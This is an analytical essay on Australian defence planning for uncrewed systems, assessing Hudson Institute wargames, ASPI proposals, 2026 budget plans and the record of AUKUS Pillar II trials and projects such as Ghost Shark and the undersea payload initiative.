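The exercises could not test whether cost imposition deters an attack, because the script had the attacker go to war. For even a rough test, Hudson would have had to let the attacking players weigh their expected losses and call off the attack.

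The exercises also could not show that uncrewed systems are a better buy than crewed ones, because every team had the same crewed forces and could spend its money only on uncrewed systems. Clark and Byrd had practical reasons for this restriction, since Australia is unlikely to cancel ships that support jobs or aircraft already under contract. But the case for uncrewed systems therefore rests on their arguments about cost and personnel, with little added by the games.

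The authors list several other limits. They used one scenario and one enemy force, which had no small drones. The game accounted for refuelling but not repairs or communications jamming. These omissions probably make the uncrewed fleet look more effective than it would be, because it would need more frequent maintenance than crewed ships and depends heavily on radio links. The published list of enemy forces also contains no bombers or ballistic missiles, although Clark and Byrd call these the main air threats to Australia. The script may have added them separately. If it didn't, the exercises provide very little evidence about the air-defence plan.

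The games are more useful for finding practical problems, such as how much depends on access to Indonesia. Clark and Byrd report that uncrewed forces could slow or stop warships near islands and in narrow straits. They give no figures for losses on either side, so it is hard to judge how well the defence worked or how much the result depended on a few lucky engagements.

### ASPI's study and Australia's current plans

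In *Aligning for advantage*, an ASPI study published the same month, Davis (2025) agrees that Australia has too few ships and aircraft and can't afford enough crewed ones. But he wants to use uncrewed systems to make denial work, whereas Clark and Byrd would abandon it. He also worries that Australia is concentrating on small numbers of sophisticated vehicles such as Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark, and argues for adding large numbers of cheap ones, including a "drone wall" across the northern approaches.

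In Hudson's exercises, players given thousands of small drones exchanged many of them for vehicles with more range, which suggests a problem with the cheap drones in this plan. Davis's argument about speed is stronger. He wants Australia to copy Ukraine's practice of testing equipment in use and updating it within weeks or months, and a fleet chosen now for 2035 could easily be out of date by then. He accepts somewhat less human control than Clark and Byrd do. He expects people to supervise autonomous systems, or to start an action and let the machine carry it out.

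The *2026 National Defence Strategy* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) still calls for deterrence through denial, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said it was "not a departure in direction" (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). But it puts more weight on self-reliance, which it defines as being able to defend Australia even when allied support may be limited. That situation is close to Hudson's scenario, but the strategy does not adopt Hudson's conclusion.

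Australia's planned spending on uncrewed systems is also roughly what Clark and Byrd assumed. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) provides A$12–15 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems over the decade to 2035–36. However, the government divides the money very differently from Hudson. It allows up to A$8.1 billion for air systems, A$4.5 billion for maritime systems and A$2.4 billion for land systems. At Hudson's prices, vessels would account for about 70 percent of the cost of its proposed uncrewed fleet and aircraft for the rest. The comparison is rough because the government's totals may include development and support as well as purchases, but Australia would have to move a lot of money from aircraft to vessels to follow Hudson's advice.

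Some individual choices are closer. The programme includes Ghost Shark and the Bluebottle surface vessel, and Defence Connect's *2026 National Defence Strategy* reports plans for a fleet of Speartooth undersea vehicles. Open Forum's *Send in the drones* reports that A$2.2–3.1 billion will go to smaller systems, which should partly satisfy Davis. He had also asked for more spending on defence against drones. In April 2026 the government more than doubled it, to as much as A$7 billion over ten years, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026).

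Hudson's plan for medium-sized uncrewed ships now looks less secure. Clark and Byrd based both types on the US Navy's Modular Attack Surface Craft programme, partly so that Australia could benefit from American development. The navy has since cancelled the programme seven months after unveiling it and invited companies to offer a range of designs instead, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program*. Australia may still be able to buy a suitable ship, but the study's prices of A$50 million and A$90 million are now even less certain.

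## Joint projects and trials as a test of Hudson's proposals

Clark and Byrd's proposed fleet would reach Australia sooner if the AUKUS partners were good at turning joint research into equipment. They conclude that the partners have done this mainly with undersea technology, and that a lack of focus has held back most of the rest of Pillar II. The record up to late 2026 supports them on the undersea work, but it is harder to tell whether a lack of focus explains the slow progress elsewhere.

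### Why Pillar II has been slow

Clark and Byrd credit the partners with fitting a British torpedo and new AI sonar software to the P-8A patrol aircraft. They also mention several rounds of trials with uncrewed vessels, some of which the American and Australian navies are bringing into service. But the partners did not set up their arrangement for joint hypersonic flight tests until 2024, and the first prize competition, on electronic warfare, did not finish until late that year.

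They blame the gap largely on the Pentagon's failure to build a formal programme around any British or Australian project. A formal programme gives a technology a budget, an office and a schedule. Without one, they write, these projects generally don't produce anything a force could field.

Focus could plausibly explain why the undersea work moved faster than hypersonics, but the dates don't prove it. The undersea group started with other advantages. The partners could put new software on a patrol aircraft already in service, and the American and Australian navies use the same heavyweight torpedo. Updating sonar software is also a much smaller job than developing a hypersonic missile, so hypersonics would probably have lagged under any management.

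The partners' own answer to the problem is the International Joint Requirements Oversight Council, modelled on a Pentagon body that reviews what equipment the American services need. Its members are the three vice chiefs of defence, who lead force design in their own militaries and are well placed to direct money towards any need they agree on.

Clark and Byrd doubt that the three governments will agree often enough. Australia mainly wants to defend its own territory at long range. The United States designed its force to fight far from home. Britain needs some of both, because it faces Russia nearby and has interests in the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean. Clark and Byrd therefore advise Australia to put its own technology projects first, especially those for countering ships, submarines and air attack. This is sensible advice for Australia, but if all three governments put their own projects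 first, Pillar II would have even less focus.

The council may not need much agreement, though. All three navies hunt submarines, for example. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026), AUKUS defence officials had already agreed on four shared operational problems in September 2024, including keeping forces supplied under attack.

### Old programmes, science projects and secret work

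Brose had made the complaint more bluntly at the Hudson Institute in August 2024. He said some Pillar II work was on "old new things", such as weapons, command systems and small underwater vehicles, which count as advanced technology but have been around for years and are hard to adapt or transfer. The rest was research, which he considered worth doing but said could stray into "science projects". He admitted that he was looking in from outside.

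Phoebe Greentree, who handled AUKUS at the Australian embassy in Washington, replied that the pillar was more than either of these and that the governments could not yet discuss some of the work. She pointed to public trials in which the partners had changed algorithms on the spot and sent them to one another's vehicles. As for the pace, she said that working as three was not easy: "If it was, we would have done a lot more of it ..."

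Nobody outside government could check her answer at the time, but it looks somewhat better now. In October 2026 the Defence Ministers revealed that Australia had been developing payloads for three uncrewed vessels, including ones that lay sea mines, launch aerial drones or leave caches of supplies. Some of the pillar's work was evidently further along than outsiders knew. But secrecy is a problem for Byrd's theory of deterrence, in which Chinese planners lose confidence because of what they see the allies do.

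### Ghost Shark

Brose's model for the pillar was Anduril's Ghost Shark underwater vehicle. In early 2022 Anduril signed a contract to deliver three of them, when it had no employees in Australia. The company and the government split the development cost equally. By August 2024, Brose said, Anduril had more than 100 engineers there and was a year ahead of schedule. It had found Australian suppliers and bought communications and navigation equipment from Britain. Brose had also heard that Ghost Shark had spent more time in the water than an older US Navy programme, but said he didn't know if that was true.

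Australia has since committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet. In October 2026 Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, said that a factory that had opened less than a year earlier was delivering vehicles to the navy "at an increasing rate", but he gave no number. These deliveries came about four and a half years after the first contract, which is a little slower than the two to four years Brose thought such projects should take but still fast for a new naval vehicle.

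Most of these claims come from people with a reason to make them. Brose was selling the product, as he acknowledged, and ministers benefit politically from opening factories. The production order is better evidence, because the government placed it after working with the prototypes. But outsiders can't judge from the order how well the vehicle can find targets or fight.

It is unclear whether Ghost Shark was a Pillar II success. The three militaries tested it together in October 2024, as Majumdar reported in *AUKUS partners test unmanned maritime systems, associated technologies*. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, argues that AUKUS trials led Australia to buy the fleet. That is doubtful, at least for the October trial, because two months earlier Brose was already thanking the government for a multi-billion-dollar place in its investment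 plans.

Ghost Shark seems to have come from outside Pillar II, as a deal between one government and one American company. Pillar II later provided a place to test it with allies. Brose's account of why the project moved quickly supports this reading. He said the Australian government analysed the problem first, asked for a vehicle that would solve a handful of problems, and insisted on a design that could take on other missions later. He contrasted this with government projects that turn into a "theory of everything". This is good evidence for Hudson's advice to start from a few operational problems, but weak evidence that three governments could follow that advice together, since only one government had to decide what it wanted.

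### Japan and cooperation by project

Murano argued for bringing Japan in project by project, as Brose wanted. He said politicians and commentators in Tokyo tended to see AUKUS as an exclusive club and to worry about being left out, while officials spoke of cooperation and never of joining. He agreed with the officials because the AUKUS countries expect to fight together and share secrets on that basis, and he did not think Japan's leaders or public were ready for the same commitment.

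He then assessed what Japan could offer. It was already developing long-range gliding missiles and had agreed to build an interceptor for hypersonic weapons with the United States, so either Japan could work with AUKUS in this field or Australia and Britain could join the interceptor project. AI and autonomy appealed to Japan because its armed forces are short of people. He saw less of a technological edge in cyber and electronic warfare, and suggested that Japan might take part as a customer or funder. He also wanted software to connect the allies' logistics systems. Japan was putting more money into ammunition, fuel, spare parts and hardened bases than into any other defence priority, yet Pillar II had no working group for logistics.

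There are several objections to bringing Japan in:

- Brose thought Japan's export rules were the most out of line with those of the AUKUS countries, and American-controlled technology would still need American approval to go there.
- Japan would bring another set of military needs. Byrd noted that the whole country lies within range of Chinese missiles, so it cannot keep its forces at a safe distance as the United States can.
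- Each new partner gives more people access to secrets.

Cooperation by project reduces all of these problems, because Japan would see only what a given project requires and would join only projects that fit its needs. But as Murano himself recognised, a country outside AUKUS doesn't know in detail what the members are discussing, so it is hard for it to tell which projects are worth joining.

Japan has since made limited progress in this direction. In July 2025 it took part for the first time in Maritime Big Play, the pillar's series of naval trials, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems* (2025). The four countries used sound signals to assign tasks to an underwater vehicle. But the partners' 2026 announcements of a joint undersea project and trials off California name only the three AUKUS members. Japan therefore appears to join experiments occasionally,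 with no publicly announced role in developing equipment.

### The record of trials

The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* is the fullest public list of results. It is a government's list of its own successes, so it is unlikely to include failures.

| Area | Main public results | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI for sonar | An Australian P-8A used jointly developed algorithms on data from the partners' sonobuoys in July 2025 | Use on an aircraft already in service |
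| Uncrewed vessels | Operators in the United States controlled vessels off Australia, and the reverse, in October 2024 | Repeated trials |
| AI and autonomy on land | Uncrewed systems helped to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing in July 2025; the partners shared drone data in England in March 2026 | Trials |
| Hypersonics | First joint test flight in July 2025 | More flights planned for 2026 to 2028 |
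| Quantum technologies | Scientists compared four Australian and four American atomic clocks in Washington in mid-2025 | Laboratory comparison |

The sonar software is the strongest item. The governments announced a demonstration of common algorithms in December 2023, and an exercise with an Australian aircraft followed about a year and a half later. The department says the software helps crews find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. It gives no figures for speed or for false alarms, which would waste a crew's time if there were many.

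The hypersonic flight slightly complicates Clark and Byrd's account because it came only about a year after the arrangement they describe as late. The clocks are much further from use.

The partners have run many early joint experiments of the kind Byrd recommended. More than 200 people tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast in an exercise that began in late 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting-edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). A one-way attack drone hit a target at range, the Speartooth underwater vehicle carried experimental payloads, and companies adjusted their equipment during the exercise. Two Australian winners of the electronic warfare prize also tested their equipment, about a year after the competition ended.

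The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported more undersea tests with the US Navy off Hawaii in July 2026, in scenarios about protecting undersea infrastructure. A British officer told the Royal Navy (2026) that his team had used Australian equipment when it needed to in a separate exercise that summer with the same aim. This result is modest but useful, because forces that can borrow each other's equipment can replace losses more easily.

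The harder part of Pillar II seems to be buying what works, and more exercises won't fix that by themselves. A shortage of joint experiments is probably not what is holding Pillar II back.

The prizes are too small to fix it either. The second competition, on undersea communications and autonomy, opened in spring 2025. Four companies, three British and one American, shared £3 million in May 2026. Three Australia-based companies then shared A$6.2 million, according to a July report, *Australian firms win $4.3m in AUKUS undersea technology contracts* (Singsit, 2026). Together, the awards come to roughly A$12 million, less than a third of the A$40 million that Hudson's study allows for one extra-large underwater vehicle.

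The money at least led quickly to trials. Two of the British winners took their products to California in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). One brought a tool that predicts how well underwater communications will work in given conditions. The other brought software that lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from commanders, which should help when an enemy jams or cuts their links.

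### The undersea payload project

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced the pillar's first "signature project", to develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, for uncrewed underwater vehicles. The first payloads should enter service in 2027, according to the British government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* (2026). The project leaves each navy free to choose its own vehicle.

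The partners have to agree only on how a payload connects to a vehicle, physically, electrically and through software. Australia can keep Ghost Shark for its long distances and Britain can develop a different vehicle, while both use the same sonar. This is a clever way around the problem Clark and Byrd see in the requirements council.

A trial in Scotland on 13 September tested one such connection. Excalibur, the Royal Navy's experimental underwater vehicle, launched an unarmed version of the torpedo that the American and Australian navies use. Rafidiarimanda reports that the US Navy's rapid capabilities office had approved the work in February 2026. That partly answers Clark and Byrd's complaint, made two months earlier, that no formal American programme used allied Pillar II technology. But the trial was a proof of concept, and the next stage will use an Anduril vehicle related to Ghost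 Shark. The Americans have gained useful data from Excalibur but have not ordered it.

The October trials ran from 5 to 25 October out of San Diego and were organised around four military tasks: hunting submarines, lethality, resupply under attack, and warfare on and near the seabed. Britain led the submarine hunt and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels and four underwater gliders, according to *UK to lead sensor work for UUVs under AUKUS partnership* (Felstead, 2026). Hudson's speakers had asked for roughly this kind of task-based exercise.

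Britain then announced that it would lead three of the payloads. One is a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many positions into a sharp picture of the seabed. Another is a sensor that a vehicle can drop to detect submarines. The third is a "non-kinetic effector", a device that acts on a target without hitting it or blowing it up. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) reports that the payloads should be available to all three fleets from 2027.

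A navy can decline to buy something that is "available", and the announcements give no quantities or prices. Even so, this is the best public test of Pillar II so far, because it has a lead country for part of the work, a short list of products and a date soon enough that people will remember it.

### Two other plans for reform

The United States Studies Centre's January 2026 brief recommends specific projects that could use existing or nearly ready technology. It proposes starting an AUKUS version of Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems, and beginning with swarming drones. It also proposes considering a link between Pillar II and the Joint Fires Network, which uses AI to combine battlefield data so that American commanders in the Indo-Pacific can decide faster. It recommends devoting the next prize competition to resupply under attack.

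The network idea looks the most practical. The Joint Fires Network already has a formal American acquisition office, and Australia and Britain have taken part in an exercise with it, so the partners could try the idea at Maritime Big Play without creating much that is new. However, the allies would be joining an American programme, which would not help the British and Australian inventions that Clark and Byrd think the Pentagon neglects.

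An AUKUS Replicator would be harder, and the brief concedes that the partners would have to do more to align how they buy and build equipment. It also argues for "buying back mass" against China, whereas Byrd doubted that mass would be enough. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both favor large numbers of autonomous systems. But an AUKUS swarm for Australia's northern waters would have the same range problem as the small drones in Hudson's exercises.

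Barros's December 2026 proposal for ASPI starts from a shared operational problem and sets out a procedure, leaving the choice of project open. He would work through existing AUKUS and national institutions. He warns that trials that never lead to purchasing decisions would make it harder to keep public support for AUKUS while the submarines are still years away.

His proposal deals more directly with the step from trial to purchase, where the record is weak. But it depends on the partners agreeing about what they need, and Clark and Byrd give good reasons to expect agreement to be slow. The Studies Centre's list would get work started sooner, at the risk of choosing projects that one of the three militaries doesn't much want.

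The payload project could be a first case for Barros's preferred measure, the time from an agreed need to first fielding. If a navy puts one of the payloads into service in 2027, that will be between seven and nineteen months after the ministers' announcement. The true figure will be longer, because the partners must have agreed on the need before the announcement, on a date they haven't given.
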